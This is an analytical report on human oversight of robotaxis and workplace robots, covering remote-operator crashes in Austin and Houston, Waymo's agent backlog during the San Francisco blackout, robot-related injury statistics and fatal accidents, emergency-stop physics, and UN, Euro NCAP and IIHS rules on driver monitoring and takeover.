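In both Austin crashes, the driving system, a safety monitor in the car and a remote driver shared the task. The table combines Tesla's reports to NHTSA, as reproduced in Alvarez's *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (2026), with details from Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

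| Party | July 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Had stopped at the roadside and would not move forward | Had stopped in the street |
| Safety monitor | Requested support | Requested help with navigation |
| Remote driver | Turned left across the street, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph | Drove straight ahead and hit a construction barricade at 9 mph |

The remote driver made the final error each time, but the monitor was closer to the obstacle and presumably had a better view. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places the monitor behind the wheel, whereas Tesla's reports state only that a monitor was present. A person behind the wheel could probably have braked, but the reports do not state whether either monitor tried to stop the car.

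The monitor and the remote driver may each have relied on the other. A monitor who has just requested help may assume that the remote driver can see the fence, and the remote driver may expect the monitor to speak up if the path is blocked. Tesla could reduce this risk by having the monitor confirm that the way is clear before the car moves, and by making the monitor responsible for stopping the car.

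Tesla's letter to Markey describes remote driving as a last resort. A remote driver can take control only at 2 mph or less and cannot exceed 10 mph. Both crashes happened below 10 mph, so the cap limited the damage but did not prevent the collisions.

Electrek describes a third crash, in Houston in May 2026, when a car that a remote operator was guiding out of a dead-end road went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports would not include successful interventions.

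### Why people err from a distance

Delay affects a remote driver twice, because the picture arrives late and so does the command. The extra distance is simple to calculate:

extra distance = speed × (video delay + command delay)

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 1.2 metres at 9 mph (4 m/s), the speed of the January crash, and 4.7 metres at 35 mph. A driver's reaction time of one second would add another 4 metres at 9 mph.

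Delay also makes steering unstable, because the driver corrects an error that has already grown or disappeared. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) tested lane changes on a sloping outdoor road. At walking pace (1.2 m/s), with a delay of 500 milliseconds and no computer assistance, a wheel ended up an average of 15 centimetres over the lane border. The average comes from three trials, so the exact distance is unreliable, but the delay was clearly too long even at that speed.

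*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports 30 simulated lane-keeping runs at each of six delay settings. The car strayed further from its path as the video delay grew. Delaying the commands as well made the car even less stable, and more runs ended early. Performance worsened out of proportion to the delay, so a connection that is safe at 100 milliseconds may be much less safe at 200. According to the review *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, variable delay is even harder to handle than constant delay, presumably because drivers cannot learn to allow for it.

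A remote driver also sees only what the cameras show and cannot feel the car move. Someone in the driver's seat can feel a wheel start to climb a kerb or the car tilt on a slope, and can stop before the car goes much further. These cues might have helped in the July and Houston crashes, although Tesla has not published what its operators saw.

Practice helps remote drivers, but those who only rescue stuck cars get little of it. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed remote driving on streets in Las Vegas and found that safety-related events, such as braking late for traffic signs, were most frequent among drivers with less than 200 km of experience. If a typical rescue covers 50 metres, a remote driver would need 4,000 rescues to reach 200 km.

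Remote workers also join events that are already under way. A Waymo agent responds to one car's request, then returns to a pool to wait for a request from another. The agent in Michigan may never have seen the bus pull up and extend its stop arms.

### One pool of agents for many cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. This ratio can work if requests are short and arrive at different times. But on 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city, and many cars needed help at once.

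Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes asks a remote agent for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day. It also reports that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and that late answers added to congestion. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, officials at a later city hearing heard that at least three Waymo vehicles had obstructed emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes.

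A queue can form quickly when requests arrive faster than agents can answer them. In a hypothetical fleet, 70 agents who each need 20 seconds per request can together answer 210 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars each send one request every four minutes, 250 arrive each minute and the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After half an hour, 1,200 requests are waiting and a new one takes nearly six minutes to reach an agent. Agents may also answer less carefully under this pressure, though Waymo has not published error rates for that day.

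More agents would shorten the queue but might not clear the streets. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone may have had to free them in a particular order, which is hard for an agent who deals with one car at a time.

### What the companies told the Senate

The table shows what the companies disclosed in their letters and in follow-up messages to Markey's office.

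| Company | Remote driving | One-way delay | Length of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | 7 hours 45 minutes |
| Motional | No | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms | Not given |
| Tesla | Up to 10 mph | Not given | 7.5 hours of active work |
| Waymo | No | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | About 9 hours |
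| Zoox | No | At worst 333 ms | Not given |

May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, some of them at night, which is three times as long as Uber let its test operators drive after the Tempe crash. Aurora's staff respond to requests instead of watching a road continuously, but fatigue can still cause them to misjudge an image.

Senator Markey's office found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, and that only Waymo uses agents abroad. About half of them work in the Philippines and need a local driving licence, but not an American one. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote operations, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

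The refusal to disclose is the most serious of these findings, because it prevents outsiders from estimating error rates. The concern about distance is weaker, because an agent in the Philippines receives the picture only a tenth of a second later than one in Michigan, and both need several seconds to read the question and reply. The delay would matter much more for remote driving, which Waymo does not do. Moreover, the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in the United States.

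Waymo and May Mobility also declined to list incidents in which remote assistance had played a part, calling the information confidential. Motional said it had not had any. The Austin case is unusually well documented because the bus carried cameras that film passing vehicles. Without such cameras, a similar mistake might leave no public record.

### Whether the vehicle remains in charge

The companies argue that an agent's mistake cannot make a vehicle drive dangerously, because the driving system checks all advice against what it senses. In its letter, Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Waymo adds that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for advice before an agent answers. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that it follows industry best practice on remote assistance.

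This argument is good for obstacles, which a car can detect whatever the agent advises, but much weaker when the software must interpret what it detects, such as whether a bus's signals are active.

Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, attacks the argument with a thought experiment about a shuttle that steers itself along a fixed route:

1. A driver on board uses pedals to stop and go at traffic lights.
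2. The driver moves to a remote office with a video feed.
3. Two buttons, "stop" and "go", replace the pedals.
4. Software makes most of the decisions, and the driver steps in when it errs.
5. The driver connects only when the software is unsure and displays the question "Is this light green or red?"
6. The company renames the driver a "remote assistant" and changes nothing else.

At every step, a person who wrongly chooses "go" at a red light sends the shuttle into the junction. Koopman concludes that this person remains responsible throughout, and that anyone whose advice is likely to change a vehicle's behaviour in a way that affects safety owes other road users a duty of care. In a similar real incident in January 2024, a Waymo went through a red light after a remote operator's incorrect command, and a moped rider lost control and fell. No injuries were reported.

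Koopman's concern is partly legal. Victims can sue a negligent driver and often the driver's employer, but if no person was driving, they have to prove that the product was defective, which is harder and more expensive. The thought experiment is convincing for questions whose answer determines whether the car moves, but less so for a suggested path that the car checks for obstacles. A duty of care could also leave an agent blamed for a badly worded question, unless courts also hold the company responsible for it.

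How much the vehicle's own check protects people is something companies could measure:

unsafe moves = requests × share of answers that are dangerously wrong × share of those that the vehicle carries out

The companies have not published how often their cars send requests to remote operators, how often the answers are dangerously wrong, or how often the cars carry out those wrong answers. To illustrate with invented rates, if Waymo's cars sent one request per 1,000 miles, they would send 4,000 a week over 4 million miles. If one answer in 1,000 were dangerously wrong and the cars carried out half of those, they would make two unsafe moves a week. Waymo says it tests before every software release that its cars refuse unsafe path suggestions, so it may already have some data on how often they carry out wrong answers. It could run the same test with wrong answers about school buses and traffic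 lights.

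## Accident records from workplaces with robots

A remote operator's mistake usually endangers someone else, but in a factory or warehouse the person who makes the mistake is often the one within reach of the machine. Official records of these workplace accidents cover many more cases than the public record on robotaxis does, but often describe each case in only a few sentences.

### Counts of deaths and injuries

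US injury databases have no standard code for robots, so researchers have to find the cases by reading descriptions. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and checked each match by hand. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) did the same with claims to Ohio's state insurer. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) used severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator.

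| Study | Record | Years | Cases | Fixed robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | US deaths at work | 1992–2017 | 41 | 34 | 7 |
| Sanders and colleagues | Severe injury reports to OSHA | 2015–2022 | 77 | 54 | 23 |
| Suresh and colleagues | Compensation claims in Ohio | 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 937 | 64 |

In another 75 Ohio claims, it was unclear whether the robot was fixed or mobile. In the severe injury reports, fixed robots mainly caused finger amputations or fractures to the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly caused leg and foot fractures.

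The share of robot accidents that are fatal varies widely between records. *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* (Anandan, 2015) reports 37 robot accidents in OSHA files from 1984 to 2013, of which 27 (73%) were fatal. In Ohio, only one of the 1,076 claims was for a death, and 85% involved no more than medical care and a week off work. A fifth were for strains and similar injuries, for example from loading parts, in which the robot may not have hit anyone.

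All these counts are probably too low. Layne believes the keyword search missed some deaths. According to IndustryWeek's *Robot Safety*, the same US research institute, NIOSH, had earlier identified at least 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015. That is about 50% more in a shorter period, perhaps because the researchers used a broader definition of a robot. Injuries are easier to miss than deaths. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026) cites estimates that up to 70% of work injuries are missing from official databases, partly because workers are afraid to report them.

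The severe injury reports also cover only 32 of 54 US states and territories, according to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*. The rest run their own workplace safety programmes, including Michigan, which tied with Ohio for the most deaths in Layne's count.

None of these studies can give an injury rate per hour of work near a robot. Ohio's claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards helped. This is plausible, but they did not have reliable employee numbers, and the data exclude most very large employers because they insure themselves. The number of people working near robots may also have changed.

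The concentration of accidents in manufacturing is similarly hard to interpret. Manufacturing accounts for 78% of the US deaths and 75% of the Ohio claims. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports that it also accounts for more than 95% of 369 accidents that injured robot operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019. But 89% of Korea's industrial robots are in manufacturing, so the Korean figure mostly reflects where the robots are.

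### Maintenance and restarts

At least 24 of the 41 people in Layne's study (59%) died during robot maintenance. The descriptions specify the task in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those 17 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Layne notes that studies in Japan and Sweden also found many injuries during repair, testing, setup and programming.

Maintenance appears in 42% of the deaths from 1992 to 2004 and 73% of those from 2005 to 2017. The increase may reflect more detailed descriptions of the later deaths rather than more dangerous maintenance. The share of descriptions that named the type of robot also rose, from 53% to 91%.

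Maintenance would also account for a high share of deaths if fences work, because they keep people away from a robot during production but not during repairs. To compare the risks, researchers would need to know how long people spend on each activity. Suppose maintenance took up 10% of the time people spent working with robots but accounted for 59% of deaths. An hour of maintenance would then be about 13 times as deadly as an hour of other work.

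The danger often comes from a machine that has stopped but still has power. In December 2015, a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water-bottling plant in Washington State. Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), which uses preliminary data, gives the likely sequence:

1. A strip of plastic wrap hung from the raised forks into the area that the safety sensors scanned.
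2. The vehicle stopped and sounded an alarm.
3. The coordinator reached under the forks to remove the plastic, probably outside the sensors' view, without first pressing the emergency stop.
4. The sensors no longer detected an obstacle, so the vehicle resumed its task and lowered the forks onto the coordinator.

The manufacturer's manual required workers to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle, which would have kept the vehicle stopped until someone reset it by hand. Without that step, removing the obstacle restarted the vehicle. The coordinator may have thought that the vehicle was off, or may have known that it would restart and expected to be quick. A vehicle that always waited for a manual reset would have protected someone who forgot the rule, but staff would have had to reset it every time a stray piece of plastic stopped it.

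Interlocks cut power to a robot when someone opens a gate, but they can fail to protect a worker who is inside when the gate is closed. In February 2019, a worker entered a machine to troubleshoot a laser and closed the interlocked door. The robot arm then struck the worker and ruptured their intestines, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*.

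Other workers avoid the gate. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) describes the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a Japanese maintenance worker. Unhooking the fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada jumped over it and then accidentally activated the arm. His colleagues did not know how to switch the robot off.

### Slips and the pressures behind them

Some accidents begin with a slip. In *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues describe an operator who was wearing the remote control of a demolition robot at the waist. While moving a power cable, the operator accidentally bumped the control against the robot, which moved and crushed the operator against a wall. The operator had not put the robot in emergency stop mode.

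Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old temporary worker at the car parts maker Ajin in Alabama, died after a robot arm struck her in June 2016. The assembly line had stopped, and she had entered a cell containing several robots to deal with a sensor fault when a machine started up. Nobody in the cell had followed the lockout procedure, in which workers cut the power and secure the switch so that nobody can restart the machine.

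Supervisors tolerated entry without lockout, so it would be misleading to call the accident her slip. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* states that in the previous 15 minutes, workers had entered cells without lockout at least five times in front of supervisors, who did not intervene. Supervisors had done it themselves twice. Ajin had a written procedure but knew that supervisors had not enforced it effectively for at least two years. The company pleaded guilty to a wilful safety violation and had to pay $1.5 million in fines and restitution.

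If workers entered at that rate throughout an eight-hour shift, they would have made about 160 entries without lockout. Nearly all of these must have ended without injury, so workers would have come to believe from experience that the shortcut was safe. Another training session would probably have achieved little while supervisors were taking the same shortcut.

Production pressure may have contributed, since lockout takes time and the line had already stopped. But the Department of Justice does not mention production targets. To show that the targets played a part, investigators would need to know what output the plant expected and what happened to teams that fell short.

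Layout and training played a clearer part in the death of a 34-year-old die-casting operator in 1984. The operator crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal, and the back of the robot crushed the operator against a fixed pole. According to CDC (1985), neither the operator nor the other workers seemed to recognise the pole as a hazard. Hackaday reports that the operator had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. Better training might have taught the operator that the pole was dangerous, but moving the pole would have protected even a worker who broke the rules.

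Temporary workers may need particular attention. Temporary staffing agencies accounted for 114 of the Ohio claims, 98 of which involved manufacturing workers. Suresh and colleagues point out that temporary workers are often unfamiliar with the site and poorly trained. These claims can't establish whether temporary workers were at higher risk than permanent staff, because the number of temporary workers near robots is unknown.

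### What an emergency stop can and cannot do

At the bottling plant, the emergency stop would have worked as a precaution before the coordinator reached under the forks. It is much less useful once a robot is moving towards someone. The distance a robot covers before it stops is roughly:

stopping distance = speed × (reaction time + machine delay) + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

An arm moving at 1 m/s travels a metre while a person takes one second to react and press the button. The table also assumes that the machine takes 0.1 seconds to respond and then slows by 5 m/s every second.

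| Arm speed | While the person reacts | Machine delay | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.50 m | 0.05 m | 0.03 m | 0.58 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.00 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 1.20 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.00 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m | 2.60 m |

At any of these speeds, the arm would reach a worker standing half a metre away before the button could stop it. Stronger brakes would make little difference at 1 m/s, because the arm covers most of the distance before braking begins. An automatic sensor that reacted in 0.1 seconds would reduce the total stopping distance to 0.3 metres and stop the arm in time. Robot standards use similar calculations to set separation distances.

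One second is also optimistic, because the worker in danger may be facing away or unable to reach the button, and a colleague has to notice the problem before pressing it. When a robot killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979, nobody found his body for half an hour.

Even a stop that comes in time can injure someone. If a gripper needs power to hold on, cutting the power makes it drop its load. Two-legged robots also need power to stay upright, and some models weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kg). Michele Silva, a safety engineer quoted in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, warns that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you".

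Having a person decide whether to stop the robot would not solve this. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) describes falls in which a humanoid's foot slips, its torso twists and its weight shifts sideways, all within about 1.2 seconds. A supervisor who needed one second to react would have 0.2 seconds left, and cutting the power could make the fall worse. The German company Neura Robotics told Mint that its humanoid first tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. This should reduce the area in which it can hit someone, but people would still have to keep clear.

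### Humanoids and robots run by learned models

In mid-2026, humanoid makers told Mint that they did not know of anyone whom one of their robots had seriously hurt or killed. The confirmed incidents are mostly mishaps at shows and in public places. Kikar HaShabbat's *חשש גובר מהשלכות כניסת רובוטים*, an Israeli summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes two of them:

- At an amusement park in Xinjiang, China, a humanoid performing martial arts kicked a child. Official reports stated that the child was not seriously hurt, and the organisers stopped the show.
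- At a restaurant in California, a robot moved uncontrollably, hit a table and sent dishes and food towards the diners.

In both cases, members of the public were within reach of a machine they could not stop. The Chinese engineer whose humanoid kicked the controller away was in the same position. These incidents provide little evidence about learned models in particular, because a dance or martial arts routine may be a fixed sequence of movements.

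Wen collected a larger set of 126 hazardous events involving humanoid robots and people, from research papers, demonstration reports and online videos. The robot fell onto a person in 18 of them (14%), struck someone with its arm or torso in 15 (12%), and caused a hazard while stopping or restarting in 6 (5%). These are not injury statistics, and the shares depend on what people chose to film or publish. Testers can still use the events as a list of what can go wrong, including falls onto people, which do not happen with a robot arm bolted to the floor.

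The absence of known serious injuries is weak evidence of safety, because few humanoids work close to people. For example, the US company Agility's robots at a car parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage. Suppose humanoids had worked beside people for 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years, without a serious injury. By the classical calculation used earlier for test fleets, this would show with 95% confidence only that such injuries happen less often than about once every 17 working years.

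Official counts cannot yet fill this gap. None of the counts above extends beyond 2022, and NIOSH's web page *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024), updated in October 2026, still cites the death count that ends in 2017. Most of the robots in that count seem to have been traditional industrial machines. The Ohio study classes 76% of its claims as collaborative, but this label describes the task, such as assembly or welding, and does not mean the robot was a collaborative arm designed to work safely beside people.

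Perlo and colleagues cite reports of more industrial injuries after workplaces introduced AI-controlled robots. Neither Layne nor Suresh and colleagues recorded whether a learned model controlled the robot, so their data cannot confirm those reports.

Learned control could make maintenance accidents harder to avoid. Watching two cycles did not protect the employee who died in 2018, even though the machine repeated a program, and a robot that chooses its movements each time would be harder to predict from observation. But a robot that reliably recognised people could stop before hitting someone who had misjudged it. Suresh and colleagues suggest that injury reports include the robot's model number. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would also need the software version, whether a learned model controlled the robot, and how many hours people had worked within its reach.

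## What vehicle regulations and robot standards require to be tested with people

Vehicle regulations and robot standards contain many assumptions about people, such as how soon a driver takes over, how fast a worker walks and how hard a blow must be to cause pain. They seldom require a manufacturer to check these assumptions with ordinary people using the machine it wants to sell. More often, testers press a robot against a force sensor, drive a car at a dummy, have a colleague act out inattention, or read a document that explains why the design is safe.

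Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, such as Japan and the members of the EU, require an authority to approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly acts afterwards. Robot standards from ISO, the international standards body, are voluntary, although customers and safety laws often make them hard to avoid.

### Regulation 157: ten seconds to respond

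UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, was the first international regulation for a Level 3 system. It covers automated lane keeping on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original limit was 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised it to 130 km/h. The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand:

1. The car issues the demand. Before a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, it must do so early enough to stop in time without the driver's help. For an unexpected event, it must do so on detection.
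2. The car keeps driving and makes the warning more intense within 4 seconds.
3. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a controlled stop, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand unless something has failed severely.
4. It turns on the hazard lights and slows down, normally by no more than 4 m/s², until it stands still or the driver takes over.

At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in the 10 seconds and another 163 metres while it slows to a stop. It therefore has to issue the demand at least 524 metres before a planned event. At 60 km/h, the distance is about 201 metres.

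Ten seconds is longer than most simulator experiments give drivers to take over, but an estimated 1% of older drivers who had been reading would still not have acted by then. Stopping the car when the warning ends protects these drivers better than a longer warning would, but it can leave the car stationary in a motorway lane. If an unexpected obstacle is less than 10 seconds away, the car has to brake or swerve by itself.

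The car must also check that the driver is available by detecting at least two separate signs, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. If it does not detect them, it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. These signs show that the driver is awake, but a driver absorbed in a film also blinks and moves, and may know nothing about the traffic.

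Most of the regulation's track tests examine how the car responds to a stationary obstacle, a vehicle ahead, or a vehicle that cuts in. The regulation offers a model of a careful driver for deciding which cut-in collisions the car should avoid. This driver needs 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and would travel 42 metres in that time at 130 km/h. The manufacturer justifies the car's checks that the driver is available with documents, and the regulation does not require a minimum number of ordinary drivers to show that they can take over after, for example, reading for half an hour.

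### Regulation 171: keeping a Level 2 driver engaged

For partial automation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) warns of over-reliance because drivers are likely to trust a better system more and supervise it less. It requires manufacturers to guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse.

The car must monitor the driver's hands, eyes or both. It must warn a driver whose eyes have been off the road for 5 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 167 metres, and escalate the warning if the driver doesn't respond. If the driver still does nothing, the car must stop safely. A car that can change lanes by itself or with the driver's confirmation must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane on a motorway when this is safe.

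Some provisions address problems that investigators found in the Ford crashes. The assistance system must not switch off emergency braking that is active. It also must not let drivers set a standing margin above the speed limit, whereas BlueCruise allowed up to 20 mph. When the car recognises a lower speed limit, it must reduce its set speed, although the manufacturer may let the driver reject the change. Manufacturers must also document any limit that the system cannot detect and convince the authority that this does not make the car unsafe.

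A regulation's wording determines how an authority checks each requirement. "Shall" means the car must comply in every relevant test. "Shall aim to" allows for circumstances in which the car cannot comply. "Shall be designed to" is used when performance is hard to measure, so the authority examines the design instead. The requirement to keep the driver engaged uses this last wording. A manufacturer therefore shows that it has prevented over-reliance by fitting the prescribed displays, monitoring and warnings, and does not have to show that drivers rely on the car less.

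UNECE acknowledges that monitoring cannot directly detect a driver whose mind is elsewhere. The *Briefing* from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, likewise objects to treating eyes on the road as proof of attention. The Swedish test-track crashes support this objection, since those drivers were looking at the object they hit.

Approval combines an audit of the manufacturer's documents, tests on a track and on public roads, and monitoring of cars in use. Only the monitoring is certain to involve ordinary drivers over months, but its definition of a safety-critical occurrence covers only collisions that happen while the system is on or on standby and that injure someone or set off an airbag. If a driver switched the system off a second before impact, the crash would fall outside the definition. The US reporting rule counts the system as in use if it was on at any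 time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

The rules are also becoming more permissive. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), UN delegates endorsed standards in January 2026 that open the way to more capable Level 2 systems, including ones that start manoeuvres themselves and allow hands-off motorway driving. ETSC expects hands-off drivers to pay less attention and react more slowly, but the evidence is mixed, since drivers on the Swedish track crashed about as often with their hands on the wheel as without. Manoeuvres that the car starts may be the greater concern, because the driver has to judge a manoeuvre they didn't choose while the car is already carrying it out.

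### Regulation 185: a safety case and a ready user

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted Regulation 185 for automated driving systems, along with a global technical regulation with matching technical content. The vehicles covered include cars, vans, lorries and buses (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Regulation 185 is not yet in force and cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because countries have six months from the treaty notice of 30 July to object. More than a fifth of them would have to object to block it (United Nations, 2026).

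The new rules rely less on set tests than Regulation 157 does. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It does this in a safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence. The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and real roads, and the authority can run its own tests to confirm it. An audit also covers how the company manages safety.

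Under the UN rules, as described in *The UN GTR for ADS* by the car security company AUTOCRYPT, some automated driving systems need a fallback user, who must take over on request. The car must check that this person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody responds, it must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for what this field more often calls a minimal risk condition.

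Under the regulation, a user is ready when "suitably engaged", which depends on their contact with the steering wheel and where they are looking. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) divides the relevant area into zones (the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display), and a look at one zone may be enough, depending on the system and the situation. In principle, a user could hold the wheel, look at the speedometer and count as ready without having seen the road.

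The same draft comes closest to requiring tests with ordinary people. It proposes that test users reflect the skills and behaviour of expected customers and that not all of them be engineers. It also encourages manufacturers to explain how they chose the number of participants. But for another provision on whether a company has tested the fallback response sufficiently, the European Commission proposed removing references to user numbers and statistical methods.

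If 30 people take over without a failure, a company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 10 users would fail. To be as confident that fewer than 1 in 100 would fail, it would need about 300 people and no failures. The guidance creates no new obligations, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for its adoption.

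The UK points out in an October 2026 paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provision for assessing them. Remote assistance is also on the list of topics for later work. A manufacturer's safety case could include tests of its remote agents, but the regulation does not yet set out how an authority should judge an agent's answer about a school bus.

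Once vehicles are in use, manufacturers must notify authorities of critical events promptly and report on wider trends periodically. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, wants US reports to state whether the system had requested a takeover, whether anyone was helping remotely, and how far the vehicles had driven. With these details, regulators could begin to calculate how often takeovers fail, which they cannot do from current crash reports.

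### The 2026 proposal for drivers who are not ready

Suppose a Level 3 car requests a takeover, the available time runs out, and the driver has one hand on the wheel but is still looking at a phone. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed clearer rules for this moment. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises the proposals, the handover would work as follows:

1. The car signals the start through more than one sense and stops any film or game that it was providing.
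2. If the car started the handover and the user does not re-engage as expected, the warnings escalate.
3. The car reduces its control gradually as the user takes over, and can take full control back if the vehicle is not under safe control.
4. If time runs out and the user is not suitably engaged, the car cancels the handover and brings itself to a mitigated risk condition. If the user had started the handover, the car may resume automated driving instead.
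5. The car informs the user that it has cancelled the handover, and why.

The proposals would also change what counts as ready. The user would have to be in a position to operate the controls, rather than just touching the wheel, and would have to respond appropriately to the transfer. The car could also require the user to look at several relevant areas instead of one.

This last condition is the most valuable because it checks what the user does, not just posture and gaze, but it is also the hardest to define. A gentle steering correction is an appropriate response on a clear road but not when a lorry has stopped ahead. The third step is also risky, because if a driver swerves around something the car has not detected, the car might steer back towards it. Both problems are hard to resolve by analysis alone, so manufacturers would need to try the procedure with users who do not know what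 is coming.

The rules are even less specific about what follows a stop. *Automated vehicles* (2026) finds no detailed requirements in EU, German, Swiss or US rules for returning to normal operation from a minimal risk condition, though a 2024 ISO standard requires human interaction before a vehicle resumes. The driverless forklift that killed a worker in Washington State resumed its task when the worker removed an obstacle.

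### How Euro NCAP and IIHS rate driver monitoring

Two consumer testing programmes set more specific criteria for monitoring than the regulations do. Neither programme can stop a car from being sold, but manufacturers want good ratings.

Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, introduced detailed criteria for driver monitoring in 2023 and made it a larger part of its ratings in 2026. To score, a car has to recognise these states:

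| Driver's state | How Euro NCAP defines it |
|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road of 3 to 4 seconds |
| Repeated short distraction | Looks away that add up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more |
| Unresponsive driver | Eyes closed for 6 seconds, or no look back at the road within 3 seconds of a warning |

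The second criterion covers the repeated short glances that BlueCruise's timer missed. If a driver repeatedly looks at a phone for 2 seconds and then at the road for 1 second, the total time spent looking away reaches 10 seconds within 14 seconds. A timer that only measures single looks of 5 seconds would never warn the driver.

The monitoring also has to work for drivers of different ages, heights and skin tones, and for people who wear glasses. A camera that works well for a company's engineers may fail for some of its customers. Manufacturers supply much of the evidence themselves, and testers check parts of it by following a script of head and eye movements.

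Euro NCAP grades motorway assistance separately and does not let a capable system compensate for weak driver engagement. In its 2020 tests, the Tesla Model 3 scored 87 out of 100 for assistance but 36 for engagement. Together, the two contributed only 36 points, and the car received the second-lowest of four grades. This scoring fits the model in which uncaught errors depend on both the driver and the machine.

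IIHS rates the safeguards around partial automation. Its criteria for a good rating include:

- The system monitors both the driver's gaze and hands.
- It gives two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message, within 10 seconds of inattention. Before 20 seconds, it adds a third kind or begins to slow down.
- If the driver never responds, the car slows down, calls for help and locks the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip.
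- The automation will not work if the driver has unfastened the seat belt or switched off emergency braking.

In the first ratings, in March 2024, IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good. Most manufacturers had left out safeguards that at least one competitor had already fitted, so technical difficulty was probably not the main obstacle.

The test drivers in both programmes pretend to be inattentive for a few minutes. These tests reliably show whether a warning comes on time, but not whether customers will obey it after a month. The Tesla drivers in the Massachusetts study learned how long they could ignore each reminder, which a scripted test would not have revealed.

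### How far US federal rules differ

No US federal safety standard requires driver monitoring in a Level 2 car, and Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force. A manufacturer can therefore sell a monitoring system in the US without first showing a regulator that it works. NHTSA can still treat a poor system as a defect, as its BlueCruise investigation shows, but usually only after crashes.

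The global technical regulation does not automatically change this. Under the 1998 agreement, the US is expected to start a process to adopt some or all of it, but can decline if it gives its reasons in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters on how vehicles communicate with users and on remote assistance, with comments open until July 2027.

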